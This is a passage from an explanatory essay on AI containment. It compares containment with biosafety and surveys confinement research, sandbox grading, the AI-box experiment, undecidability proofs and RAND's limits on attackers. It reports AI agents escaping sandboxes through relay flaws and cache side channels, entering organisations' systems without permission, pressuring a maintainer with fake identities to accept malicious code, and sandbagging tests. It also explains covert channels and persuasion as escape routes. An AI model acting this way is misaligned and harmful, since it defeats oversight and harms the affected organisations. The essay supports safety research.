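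This undermines the reasoning that made the Mars rules possible. The European Science Foundation's experts could limit the chance of a release without knowing what the sample held, because the chance that a seal leaks hardly depends on whether the sample contains life. But the ability that makes an AI system dangerous outside containment also makes it more likely to get out. A developer therefore cannot estimate the chance of release without knowing how good the model is at hacking, which is what OpenAI was trying to measure in July. Developers come closest to the Mars rule when they remove a connection, since a program can't send data through a network card that isn't there, however skilled it is. Even then, side channels and the people who read the output remain possible ways out.

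An AI system can also study its enclosure by listing the files it has access to, trying connections to see which ones fail, and reading the error messages. It may also distort the assessment that decides how tightly to contain it. Biologists have never had to allow for that, because a virus does not become milder when it is measured. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI systems, which might conceal dangerous capabilities, with older dangerous industries, where safety practice grew out of learning from accidents. According to News Anyway, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra acknowledges that the model can deliberately underperform in adversarial tests without detection. This does not establish that the model does so in ordinary assessments.

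An AI system's useful output also seems harder to make safe than a laboratory's. A laboratory can sterilise everything that leaves the building and still publish what it learned. Vaccine makers sell a product grown from the pathogen, but they can kill the virus first and the vaccine still works. No comparable treatment seems to exist for a model's code or advice, which has to be intact to be useful. People can inspect it, and sometimes that is enough. In one test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent invented online identities and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. IBTimes UK reports that a human reviewer rejected the code.

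Pathogens and AI models can both replicate, and the essay on the biosafety manual suggests treating a model's ability to do so as the equivalent of infectiousness. But their copies spread differently. Anyone with a stolen file of weights can duplicate it perfectly and send it across the world in hours, but needs expensive hardware to run it, whereas a virus needs only a host. IBTimes UK exaggerates an agent's independence when it contrasts a pathogen, which needs "a host, a border, and time", with an agent that needs only an open connection. An agent that reaches outside systems without taking its weights still runs on its developer's computers, and the developer can switch it off. However, what the agent leaves behind may keep running without it. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a software package designed to make a target system install it automatically.

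### Runs that leave a record

In some ways AI is easier to study than biology, because developers can go back through past tests, while biologists cannot replay several months of work at a bench. After the July break-in, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems without permission, or about one per 47,000 tests. Two of the three organisations had not known about it.

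Anthropic also halted all its hacking evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began. An escaped virus can't be halted that way. But the breaches dated back to April, so the evidence had been in the company's records for up to three months before anyone looked. Logs can reveal an escape afterwards, but they don't prevent it. They can also be hard to interpret. Hugging Face needed AI assistance to work out what its attacker had done.

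The larger advantage may be that AI developers can repeat their tests. They can restore the same model, give it the same task and run it a thousand times against imitation targets, changing one barrier at a time, whereas biosafety researchers mostly have to wait for accidents. OpenAI used this kind of comparison to measure how far ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software reduce attacks. However, a model may behave differently if it can tell that the targets are fake. Anthropic allows for this in its 2026 policy by declining to guarantee its safeguards against systems that may learn to detect and manipulate tests.

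### Grading the enclosure

A biologist who hears that a laboratory is level 3 knows roughly what to expect there. There seems to be no widely accepted equivalent for the sandbox around a running AI agent. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* reviews the best-known security schemes and finds threat checklists, guidance on managing risk and a scale for how much an agent may do unsupervised, but nothing that grades an individual sandbox. Its author is chief executive of Coder, which sells software development environments, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, gives some independent support from a related problem. It finds no agreed way to judge whether developers' safeguards against biological misuse are effective or to compare them between models.

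The closest thing to a common scale is the set of five security levels that RAND, an American research organisation, defined for AI companies. The levels concern the theft of model weights, so a high level gives little information about whether an AI agent already inside a company's systems can get out. Anthropic also applies them to theft, recommending security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the fourth level, to keep well-resourced attackers away from models that could help design new biological weapons.

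In March 2026 the developer georgebuilds proposed a scale for that second problem. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* divides a sandbox into seven layers and scores the strength of each: isolation from the host computer, limits on computing resources, files, network, credentials such as passwords, control over actions, and logging.

| Score | What enforces the limit |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | The program's own cooperation, so it can ignore the limit |
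| 2 | Software that the program should be unable to bypass from inside, though an operator can change it |
| 3 | The core of the operating system, irreversibly once switched on |
| 4 | The absence of the resource, such as a sandbox with no network device |

The project has scored 26 products, none of which covers all seven layers well. georgebuilds warns that the most common arrangement, a strong virtual machine with an open network and exposed credentials, gives "a false sense of security". TechRadar notes that most of the scores come from product documentation and few from hands-on tests, so they are less reliable than they look.

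TechRadar also tried to score OpenAI's July environment from public accounts but mostly could not, because OpenAI had called it "highly isolated" without naming the mechanism. The network layer looked like a 2, since all permitted traffic passed through one relay, but the agents broke through a previously unknown flaw in that relay. Under the taxonomy's rules, a sandbox counts as protected against data theft if its file, network and credential layers all score at least 2, so the July network would have met its part of the test. The score grades the type of barrier and can't reveal a hidden defect in a particular one, just as a laboratory's level would not have revealed the cracked drains at Pirbright. The scale also leaves out what happens after an escape, including how quickly a person finds out.

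Biosafety levels also match hazards to containment, which neither kind of AI scale yet does. Anthropic and OpenAI have graded what models can do, and the sandbox taxonomy grades barriers, but no accepted table matches capabilities to barriers. A usable table would also have to allow the grade to change during a task. Alabi argues that a long-running agent can gain new capabilities as it works, and that each change should prompt a new decision about which tools it may use and whether it should continue.

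## How much research has been done on containing AI?

Few researchers have written specifically about containing AI, and a handful of them produced much of the work. The barriers that AI companies use mostly come from ordinary computer security, where researchers have studied how to confine untrusted programs since the early 1970s. How neglected the subject looks depends largely on how much of that older work one counts.

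### The confinement problem

Lampson's three-page *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) asked how a company that runs somebody else's tax program on its confidential accounts could stop the program from passing the data to the program's owner. Lampson thought computer scientists already knew well enough how to keep an untrusted program away from files the customer had not shared with it, but he worried that the program would leak the data it had permission to read. The customer would usually see no sign of such a leak, whereas wrong answers would give them evidence for a complaint.

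The simplest leaks are a copy saved in the owner's files or a message to another of the owner's programs. Others are harder to notice. For example, the program can hide information in the amount it bills for the service, which the owner has to see. If the bill can be any whole-cent amount from $0.00 to $10.23, it has 1,024 possible values and carries ten bits, so thirteen bills could carry a 128-bit encryption key.

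A program can even leak data through files that it may only read. Some systems prevent one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. There, the confined program can hold a file open to signal a one and close it to signal a zero, and the owner's program reads the bit by trying to open the same file for writing. Two more files keep the programs synchronized, one to show that a bit is ready and the other to show that the owner's program has read it.

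The least obvious leak uses the computer's speed. The confined program switches between calculating and reading from the disk, and another program on the same machine measures how its own work speeds up or slows down. Lampson pointed out that, with a suitable code, any effect above zero would be enough to get a message through. He called such paths "covert channels", which are side channels that a program uses deliberately. OpenAI's agents used a closely related method in 2026 when they passed information through a processor's cache.

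A program that never calls any other program, including the operating system, cannot leak in these ways, but it can't do much. Lampson's more practical rule was that anything a confined program calls must be either confined itself or trusted not to leak. The customer decides in advance what goes into the remaining channels. For example, the customer might work out the bill from a published price list, while the operating system slows the program down or adds unnecessary disk reads so that its speed reveals nothing. Lampson warned that this could take a lot of resources. Accepting some leakage and limiting how fast it can happen takes fewer.

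Two years later, the computer scientist Steven Lipner concluded that designers could close the file and billing leaks with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert channels seemed to carry an unreasonable penalty, according to lecture notes from Purdue University. One idea was to give each program a private clock that advances only with its own activity. It was unclear whether this could work, because users can also tell time from outside the system. An agent with internet access could get the time from a web server.

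Limiting how fast data can leak protects large secrets much better than small ones. At 1,000 bits per second, a terabyte of model weights would take about 250 years to leak, but a 128-bit key would take about an eighth of a second.

AI developers deliberately break Lampson's condition that a confined program keep nothing from one use to the next. He included it because the program could otherwise store data and hand it over later. But training changes a model's weights in response to what it did, and an agent on a long task needs to keep notes. His rule about called programs still applies directly, as the flawed relay in OpenAI's July test showed.

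### A prisoner that gives advice

Lampson's program leaks data to an owner who is waiting for it, whereas writers on AI had to consider a program that might escape through its useful output. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that "confinement is intrinsically impractical". He was disagreeing with the engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and safely use their results. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's thought takes about half a minute of the captors' time. Over some years of their own time, he argued, prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

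Drexler had also suggested restricting the machine with rules. Vinge replied that rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less able than an unrestricted machine, and that competition would then favour the more dangerous kind. This argument seems to apply to physical barriers too, because a developer with looser barriers can offer a more useful product. It applies to any AI system that is more useful with more access, so it rests on weaker assumptions than the house example, which assumes that the prisoner thinks far faster than its captors and that they act on what it tells them.

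In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered putting an AI system in a simulated world, where people could watch its behaviour before giving it access to the real one. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), a survey by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, quotes his conclusion that a truly leakproof system "is impossible, or at least pointless". Anyone who observes the simulation gets information from it, and a simulation that nobody observes is useless. Chalmers still thought that simulated worlds could make early systems safer. He also wanted to keep information from leaking in, because a system that knows about people can work out how to persuade them. Today's language models don't meet that condition, because developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing.

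Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, formalised Chalmers's problem and proposed a protocol for safer confinement. He meant it to delay harm while people benefited from a superintelligent system. The protocol limits the system to answering what he called safe questions, which people could answer themselves with more time. For example, a scientist with two equally promising cancer treatments, each needing three years of work, might ask which to test first. The answer is a single bit, and if it is wrong, the scientist loses three years but still gets the cure.

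A one-bit answer leaves little room for a hidden message, but twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one message from about a million. It is also hard to think of many valuable questions that fit the rules, and users would be tempted to loosen the rules each time the system proved helpful. Yampolskiy never claimed that the protocol would hold indefinitely. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, he still thought secure long-term confinement unlikely and hoped only to gain researchers some time. He gave the example of an AI system that sends Morse code by controlling a processor's cooling fan.

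Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, examined a similar design in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), an "oracle" that would affect the world only by answering questions. They thought this might be safer than an unrestricted system but still dangerous.

### What a container would need

Much of this early work concerned what a confined system might say to people. Yampolskiy then worked with James Babcock and János Krámar on how to build the container. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) considers a careful team that has built an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most mental work about as well as a person. The team will want to test the system before using it, although nobody can be certain what it can do or will try to do. The three researchers developed the approach in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) and divided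 the work into seven problems.

| Problem | What the builder has to work out |
| --- | --- |
| Threat model | What the system might try to do, and which kinds of flaw it could find |
| Security and usability | How much protection researchers will accept before they work around it |
| Mechanisms | Which existing tools to combine |
| Sensitive information | What to keep from the system, including facts it could use to manipulate people |
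| Human factors | Who might see its messages, and which of their actions would be risky |
| Tripwires | Which signs of dangerous behaviour should set off an alarm or a shutdown |
| Graceful degradation | How the container stays secure when one part fails |

These problems affect one another. Staff need a tripwire to alert them when something goes wrong, but a full record of the incident could contain a message designed to manipulate whoever reads it, so the alarm may have to leave out some details. The container also has to hide the tripwires from the system, which could otherwise avoid or disable them.

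Babcock and colleagues also explained why an air gap would not be enough. A system with no internet connection could still falsify its test results, interfere with the monitoring or hide a copy of itself in the hardware. It could pass its safety tests by cheating, and the developer would then release it, so the container has to protect the tests as well as the outside world.

They wanted several layers of defence that used different mechanisms, and a design that independent experts could trust after long review. It also had to work with the tools AI researchers already used, including software that spreads a job over many machines, because otherwise somebody would disable an essential protection to get around a limitation. The OpenAI security engineer who objected to a simple sandbox described much the same pressure nine years later.

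The guidelines divide containment into light, medium and heavy grades. In the heavy grade, the system cannot send any message complex enough to manipulate people. Babcock and colleagues deferred guidance on which grade a particular system needs, and developers still lack it.

They argued, with good reason, that work should start early because secure systems take years of review and revision, and some improvements might require changes to widely used software. Most forecasts they cited put AGI 15 to 25 years away at the time. They did not think containment could control a superintelligent system for long. They wanted to use it to test systems until researchers had better ways to make them safe, such as teaching them human values or making them accept correction.

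### Lost standing and a partial return

Containment had a poor reputation by then. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a forum commentary, suggests that Eliezer Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, in which he played an AI and often persuaded a human gatekeeper to release him, may have helped convince early AI safety researchers that containment was a dead end. They worked on alignment instead. This is plausible, but the experiment dates from 2002 and most papers on containing AI came later, so containment's reputation among researchers seems to have declined more than the amount of research on it.

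In 2020, *On Controllability of AI* quoted an earlier work's view that researchers generally thought confinement impossible to maintain. Turchin (2021) reports that people regarded it as a low-quality solution, though he thought it could stop some dangerous systems as an additional measure. He proposed several levels of defence modelled on the safety engineering of nuclear power plants. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues published an impossibility proof in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), but Yampolskiy notes in his survey that it applies only to arbitrary programs.

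These views are less opposed to containment than they sound. Most of the pessimists doubted that anyone could contain a superintelligent system permanently. Babcock and colleagues shared that doubt but still thought containment worth building for tests. To dismiss containment altogether, one must also assume that a temporary or partial barrier has little value. People who expected superintelligence to arrive suddenly had some reason to assume this, because a partial barrier would have little time to help. If capabilities grow gradually, developers may spend years using systems that are dangerous but can't reliably escape, and a partial barrier would be much more useful for those systems.

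In 2025 RAND returned to the question with a report on whether people could devise reliable safeguards against a superintelligent agent. The forum commentary welcomed it as an attempt to revive the "long lost paradigm of AI containment". But the report concentrates on defending critical infrastructure, which is closer to protecting the outside world than to confining a model. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), also from RAND, covers what to do when human oversight fails to constrain an AI system. Neither report focuses mainly on the developer's own barriers.

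Research on the barriers themselves has also resumed. *Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (Blain, 2026) calls for developers to formally verify their sandbox code, which means proving mathematically that the software cannot behave in a certain way. Blain wrote the paper in April 2026, after testers told Anthropic's Claude Mythos model to try to escape from a sandbox and it succeeded.

One of his examples shows how the method works. A program stores items that are each 16 bytes long, and it calculates how much memory to reserve as a 32-bit number, which can be at most 4,294,967,295. For 268,435,456 items, the correct result is one more than that maximum, so the stored number wraps round to zero. The program reserves no memory, writes the items anyway and overwrites whatever was there, which may give an attacker control. An ordinary test would probably never try that number of items. A solver,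 a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, can consider every possible input at once and find this one. If the programmer then limits the input to 268,435,455 items, the solver can prove that no permitted input causes the fault.

Blain used the method to find flaws in NASA flight software, an encryption library and a messaging program, and the encryption library's developers accepted a fix. None of these is a sandbox for an AI system, so he has shown that the method finds real flaws, but not that it would have stopped an escape. Anthropic has not said which flaw Mythos used, and Blain treats the theory that it was an arithmetic error as unverified. His encodings are also small extracts that may leave out how the rest of a program behaves. Even a complete proof about the code would not rule out mistakes in how somebody set up the system. Blain works for a company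 that makes such verification software, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

### How small is the field?

Researchers' remarks give some idea of how much work has been done on AI containment, but they cover different parts of it. In 2017 Babcock and colleagues wrote that "essentially no work has been done" on stopping an AGI from tampering with data or hacking its way to the internet. They were not counting ordinary computer security or research on manipulation, where they saw encouraging progress. Blain calls one technique, the formal verification of AI sandbox code, "underexplored" compared with research on alignment, policy controls and operating systems, but he is describing only the literature he reviewed.

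Gruetzemacher (2026), of the Transformative Futures Institute, finds very little research on what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control. He uses "containment" for part of that emergency response. He contrasts the gap with "extensive work" on alignment and prevention, and prevention presumably includes research on sandboxes. His finding is therefore weak evidence that researchers have neglected barriers around a running model.

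None of these remarks is based on a count of papers, staff or money. Each also introduces a proposal to fill the gap it describes, which gives its author a reason to see a gap. The remarks support the view that particular parts of the problem have had little attention, but they cannot be used to estimate containment's share of AI safety research.

Yampolskiy's 2020 survey of whether people can control AI at all lists at least 269 references. He cites five of them, under 2%, for the idea of "boxing" AI, the usual name for containment in this literature. This is only a very rough indication of how much research exists, because a survey's references reflect its author's judgement and would miss most work on computer security.

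Yampolskiy wrote or co-wrote the 2011 protocol, the 2016 and 2017 papers on building a container, and the 2020 survey that reports a consensus against confinement. Because he contributed so much of the research and also described the state of opinion, apparent agreement between these papers is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

The total also depends on what counts as containment. Since about 2023, researchers in a field called AI control have studied how to use a model safely even if it is trying to subvert its developers' safeguards. Much of this work is monitoring, in which another model checks the first one's output, but some of it restricts what the model can do. Including this work would make containment research look considerably larger. A count of papers would also miss engineering that companies never publish, such as the details of OpenAI's July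 test environment.

### What computer security covers

Computer scientists have worked on isolation for half a century under other names, which is the strongest reason to doubt that researchers have neglected containment. Since Lampson's note they have studied confinement in operating systems, then in mobile phones and cloud computing. Cloud companies run strangers' programs on shared machines, and they would lose their business if customers could easily read one another's data. Skilled attackers have had years to look for weaknesses in that isolation. An AI developer that uses a virtual machine benefits from all of this work, and inventing a separate kind of isolation for AI would waste effort.

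Babcock and colleagues shared much of this optimism, expecting computer security tools to reduce the risk of escape substantially. But when they searched a public database of software flaws, they found that every major sandboxing or virtual machine product they checked had had a critical vulnerability discovered within the previous two years. The rate of new discoveries suggested that many more flaws remained. Such products are still useful because their makers repair known flaws, but repairs may come too late if the program inside can find the next flaw first.

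A human hacker who rents a virtual machine can also examine it, write new code and try again, so the difference between human attackers and AI models is partly one of degree. But few people have the skill, and each can work on only a limited number of machines. A developer may run thousands of copies of a capable model at once, in environments that its own staff change every day.

The larger gap is in the purpose of the isolation. A cloud company protects its machines and its other customers, but it normally lets a customer's program connect to the internet because most customers need that. A strong virtual machine can therefore work as intended while an agent inside it attacks a website. The sandbox taxonomy described earlier warns about this combination. Analysts who study computer viruses come closer to what AI developers need, because they run hostile programs on isolated machines and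 often block or simulate the network. However, they mainly want to know what the virus does, and they don't need to let it download packages or finish a week of useful work.

Lampson's method of protecting the bill is to have the customer calculate it in advance. This does not work for an agent's code or advice, because anyone who already knew what the code or advice should contain would not need the agent.

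## Would containment fail against a very capable AI?

Much of the pessimism about containment rests on three arguments: the AI-box experiment, a mathematical proof that containment is impossible, and the belief that a much cleverer mind will always find a way out. These arguments are stronger against containing a superintelligent system for years than against containing a system only for the length of a test.

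### The AI-box experiment

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, was arguing with people who wanted to keep an advanced AI system in sealed hardware, where it could communicate only by text with its programmers. He thought that a system well beyond human ability would persuade somebody to let it out. His opponents answered that they could always say no, so he offered to play the AI and try to persuade them.

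Yudkowsky describes the rules on his website. Two people type messages to each other for at least two hours. One plays the AI and the other a gatekeeper, who alone can release it. If the gatekeeper never agrees to do so, the AI player pays a sum the two settled beforehand.

The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly chooses to release the AI. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the release phrase doesn't count, and neither does getting them to accept a blueprint or an internet connection that a real system could use to escape. The AI player can't offer bribes or make threats outside the game. Inside the story, the AI player may lie freely and decides the result of every test the gatekeeper runs. For example, if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can produce one that works. The gatekeeper can ignore every argument but has to keep talking, and can't ask friends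 for advice.

Yudkowsky wrote these rules after the first two games. The players in those games had agreed only on secrecy and the minimum time, although he says he followed the later rules for the AI anyway. He played Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20. Both gatekeepers let him out, according to the forum discussion *AI in a box*. The wiki article *AI-box experiment* quotes his later account of three more games, with stakes of up to $5,000. He won the first, lost the other two and then stopped playing.

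That makes three wins in five games. Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, the usual 95% confidence interval would put his true success rate between about 15% and 95%. The sample was far from random, because in 2002 Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who advocated an AI box and said they could not imagine how an AI could persuade them. He also decided when to stop, and he stopped after two losses. Both losses came in the three games with higher stakes, which might mean that people resist better when more depends on it, but three games are too few to establish that.

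Nobody outside the games knows how Yudkowsky won. The rules forbid both players from revealing anything except the outcome unless both agree, and he has refused to explain his method because he thinks people who read the winning argument would tell themselves it wouldn't have worked on them. This is a fair point, but the secrecy also prevents anyone from checking whether he followed the rules or learning why the gatekeepers gave in. A gatekeeper who wanted the public to take AI risk seriously, for example, might have released him to help make the case. The contributor who started the *AI in a box* discussion thought Yudkowsky had probably kept to the rules, but reported that a friend was very sceptical because of the secrecy.

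Other people have since played the game. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, reports two wins, one as the gatekeeper and one as the AI. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is a gatekeeper's account of losing. These reports make it less likely that Yudkowsky's results depended on something peculiar to his own games. They can't be used to estimate a success rate, because wins by the AI player make better stories and are probably more likely to be written up.

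Still, a few games can be enough to answer the claim, made by Yudkowsky's opponents, that no argument could make them open the box. At least two people who doubted that they would open it did so, and each such case counts against relying on a person's confidence in their own firmness. The games don't show how often this would happen, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Alfonseca and colleagues were less careful, later citing the games as an experiment showing that social engineering (manipulating people to get past security) could defeat an AI system that only answers questions.

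It is also unclear whether the game makes escape look easier or harder than it would be. The person playing the AI has only human abilities and a couple of hours, whereas a real system might have months and might know a great deal about the person it was talking to. But the game gives one person the sole power to open the box, and forbids that person to leave the conversation or discuss it with anyone. A developer can let staff leave and consult colleagues, and can give the power to release the system only to people who never talk to it.

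Yudkowsky suggested versions of the game with a committee of gatekeepers, including one in which the AI can speak to each member privately and members can report those conversations to the others. He said he did not have time to run them. These versions would have been much closer to a well-designed approval system than the game he played.

### What the undecidability proof rules out

In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program and input, whether running that program on that input will harm people. This proof seems to settle the question without relying on role-playing.

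The proof builds on the halting problem. A program halts if it eventually finishes, and in 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can predict in every case whether a program will halt. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what was predicted, which would make the prediction wrong.

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm checker would also solve the halting problem:

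1. Suppose that a checker called Harm exists. For any program and input, it always finishes and always answers correctly whether running that program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then, if T finishes, does something certain to harm people.
3. T cannot harm anyone by itself, because it runs in isolation from the outside world. HaltHarm therefore causes harm if T halts, and causes none if T runs forever.
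4. Ask the checker about HaltHarm. If the answer is "harmful", T halts. If the answer is "harmless", T runs forever.
5. The checker has now solved the halting problem for an arbitrary program, which Turing proved impossible. No such checker can exist.

For example, T could search through the even numbers above 2 and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. Mathematicians have suspected since the eighteenth century that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it. The checker would have to settle that question to determine whether HaltHarm is dangerous in this case.

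The step from this result to the paper's title, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, depends on the definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine "containable" if some strategy stops it from acting on the world when there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. The proof needs the second condition. A strategy that stops every action is trivial to write, but it does not meet their definition because it also stops harmless actions.

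Most of the barriers described so far work this way. A computer with no network card cannot send any message over a network, so nobody has to decide whether a message is harmful. Similarly, when a rule allows a program to write only to one folder, the operating system checks the requested location against a list and does not need to predict what will follow. The proof has no bearing on barriers like these. Step 3 even assumes one, because T can be harmless by itself only if isolation works.

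Alfonseca and colleagues begin their argument by supposing that people have perfectly contained a superintelligent system. They then ask whether experts who test the system inside the container could guarantee that it would be safe to release. So their result is more about deciding whether to release a system than about whether a container can hold it. It is still a serious problem for the idea in the previous section of using containment to test a system before release, because no test procedure can be right about every possible system.

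The theorem rules out a checker that makes no errors, but it allows one that errs only by rejecting harmless programs. Such a checker would approve only the programs it could prove harmless and reject all the others, including many harmless ones. Blain's formal verification, covered earlier, can do this for small pieces of code. The more useful programs a checker rejects, the more pressure there will be to loosen it.

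Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk made a related objection soon after the paper appeared. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) traces the core of the argument to a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. Like Yampolskiy, they point out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs. Engineers, however, only need to understand the particular program they have written. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops, for example, is easy to predict. Likewise, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras's theorem.

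Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this. They assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program as part of its own work, so predicting the machine would mean predicting all programs. They also doubt that a more limited machine could help with problems as hard as epidemics or climate change. CSER replies that such problems are not arbitrary either, and that developers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs.

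This reply is less reassuring when applied to today's agents, which write their own programs and run them through a command line. But a developer can limit those programs from outside. For instance, if the sandbox stops every program after an hour, every program halts and the proof's construction no longer works. It may still be very hard to predict what a program will do in that hour. CSER accepts that a program can be predictable in principle and still have consequences nobody predicts in practice.

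Busy beavers show that a problem can be unsolvable in general but solvable in particular cases. A busy beaver is a very simple program that, among all programs of its size that eventually stop, writes the most symbols. No procedure can identify the busy beaver for every size. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, even the case of programs with five internal states was unsettled. The best known candidate ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other programs remained unresolved. In 2024 an online group of mathematicians and programmers resolved them and proved that no five-state program that stops runs longer than that candidate.

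Alfonseca and colleagues made their claim more modest over time. In a version they circulated in 2016, they called containment impossible in principle. In the published version, they say this only of "total containment". They also added a comparison with other undecidable problems that people handle in practice by accepting approximate answers, and concluded that in the best case the chance of error could be arbitrarily small but never zero. Biosafety and aircraft design cannot reduce the risk of failure to zero either.

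### Does the better player always win?

The most common argument against containment is that people should expect a superintelligent system to find a way out, even if they may be unable to name one themselves. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster cannot say which moves will beat them but can be almost certain of losing. Similarly, Yudkowsky, playing the AI, persuaded gatekeepers who had been unable to imagine an argument that would work on them.

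The chess comparison is right that if a security team cannot think of an attack, that is some evidence that equally capable attackers won't find one, but much weaker evidence that better attackers won't. But in chess both sides start with the same pieces and neither can change the rules, whereas the people who build a container choose where everything starts. A grandmaster with only a king cannot checkmate a beginner, because skill only helps a player choose among the available moves, and the rules allow no position in which a lone king gives checkmate.

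Computer engineers do not know the rules of their own systems as completely as chess players know theirs, because hardware and software can behave differently from their design. The flawed relay in OpenAI's July test, for example, allowed a move that nobody at the company knew about. Defenders gain most from writing the rules when the rules are simple enough to check. It is easier to be sure that a cable is missing than that a relay will handle every possible request correctly.

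How long containment has to last also matters. A chess grandmaster playing at a large disadvantage may still win if the beginner has to play a thousand games without losing one. A container around a training run must likewise hold against many attempts, whereas a container for a two-day test of one model has far fewer chances to fail. Anyone who claims that a superintelligent system would "always" escape should therefore specify what the system is connected to and how many attempts it gets.

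### Limits that apply to any attacker

In 2025 two RAND researchers, Vermeer and Heitzenrater, tried to identify what an AI could not do however intelligent it was. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a summary of their report, they object to the idea that a superintelligent system would be almost omnipotent. They suggest treating it as an extremely capable attacker that is still limited by computation, information theory and physics. They call this a hypothesis and don't claim that perfect defence is possible.

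Computation limits what an AI can do because some problems take too many steps. A 128-bit encryption key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine that could try a trillion trillion keys every second would need, on average, more than five million years to find the right one. Greater intelligence would not speed up this kind of guessing, but a very capable AI might find a shortcut that makes guessing unnecessary. For most ciphers in use, nobody has proved that no shortcut exists.

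Information theory gives a firmer limit. In a one-time pad, the sender combines the message with a random key of the same length, and only the receiver has a copy of the key. Suppose the message is a three-letter word and the key shifts each letter by a random number of places in the alphabet. Someone who intercepts the result can find a key that turns it into YES, another that turns it into NOT, and one for every other three-letter combination. All these keys are equally likely, so the interceptor learns only the message's length. This holds however intelligent the interceptor is, as long as the key is truly random, stays secret and is never reused.

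Vermeer and Heitzenrater apply these limits in a story about Alice and Bob, who want to exchange a message, and AIvan, an AI system that tries to intercept it. At first AIvan can find keys stored on a computer. Vermeer and Heitzenrater then give it greater and greater abilities, up to the invention of new physics, and Alice and Bob add protections in response. They move their keys offline, use shielding that blocks electromagnetic signals, then adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and finally resort to the one-time pad. With each step AIvan has to spend more time, computing power or energy, and runs a greater risk of detection. Vermeer and Heitzenrater think that practical security consists of imposing such burdens, because they give people time to notice and respond.

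They regard people as a side channel, since an AI system that persuades an employee to hand over a key does not need to break the encryption. They argue that persuasion is uncertain and that a failed attempt may expose the attacker. Persuasion also becomes harder if several people have to approve an action, or if each of them holds only part of a secret. For example, a secret digit such as 7 can be split among three people. Two of them get random digits, such as 2 and 9, and the third gets the digit that makes the total end in 7, which is 6. Any two of them together know nothing about the secret, because the missing digit could be anything.

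The forum commentary welcomed RAND's return to this subject but objected that most of the safeguards had already failed against ordinary people. The Stuxnet worm crossed an air gap. People can manipulate the staff who guard a shielded room or an encryption key. Bandwidth limits may not help if an attacker needs to send very little, as with the short keys in Lampson's example. The commentary also objected that the approach needs repeated, thorough security reviews, which could take years, and AI capabilities might improve too quickly to allow that.

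The examples are good ones, but none of them involved breaking a law of physics or mathematics. Air gaps usually fail because people carry storage devices and laptops across them, and encryption usually fails because somebody obtains the key. The examples therefore don't refute the RAND hypothesis as a claim about physical and mathematical limits. It looks much weaker as a claim about practice, because the safeguards depend on people following the rules every time, and the record from biological laboratories suggests that they won't.

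The story of Alice and Bob also leaves out the hardest part of containing an AI system. AIvan is an outsider trying to read a message, while an agent at work is already inside, has legitimate access to at least some of the data, and produces output that people want to use. A one-time pad can keep a message secret from an AI system, but it can't make the code that the system writes safe to run. The scenario is a good argument against the view that intelligence overcomes every obstacle, but it doesn't show that developers can put such obstacles around a system and still get useful work from it.

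### How realistic is it to limit an AI's options?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a position between the RAND researchers and the pessimists. He distinguishes between shaping what an AI system wants and controlling which options it has. *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (Carlsmith, 2025) examines the second approach, which includes containment, monitoring and making good behaviour more rewarding for the system. In an earlier series of posts on the same subject, he wrote that general pessimism about boxing had led people working on alignment to give too little attention to controlling options, especially for AI systems around the human level or somewhat above it.

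He is pessimistic about full superintelligence, however. He thinks the main difficulty is that such a system could use strategies that people had not thought of in advance. Developers could not deliberately block these strategies, and reviewers might not recognise an attack that looked like ordinary work. He expects that people would need help from other advanced AI systems to find and block them. But if only a superintelligent system can stop another, the defending systems might cooperate with the one they are supposed to restrain. OpenAI's plan to have models do most of its security work raises a weaker version of this worry.

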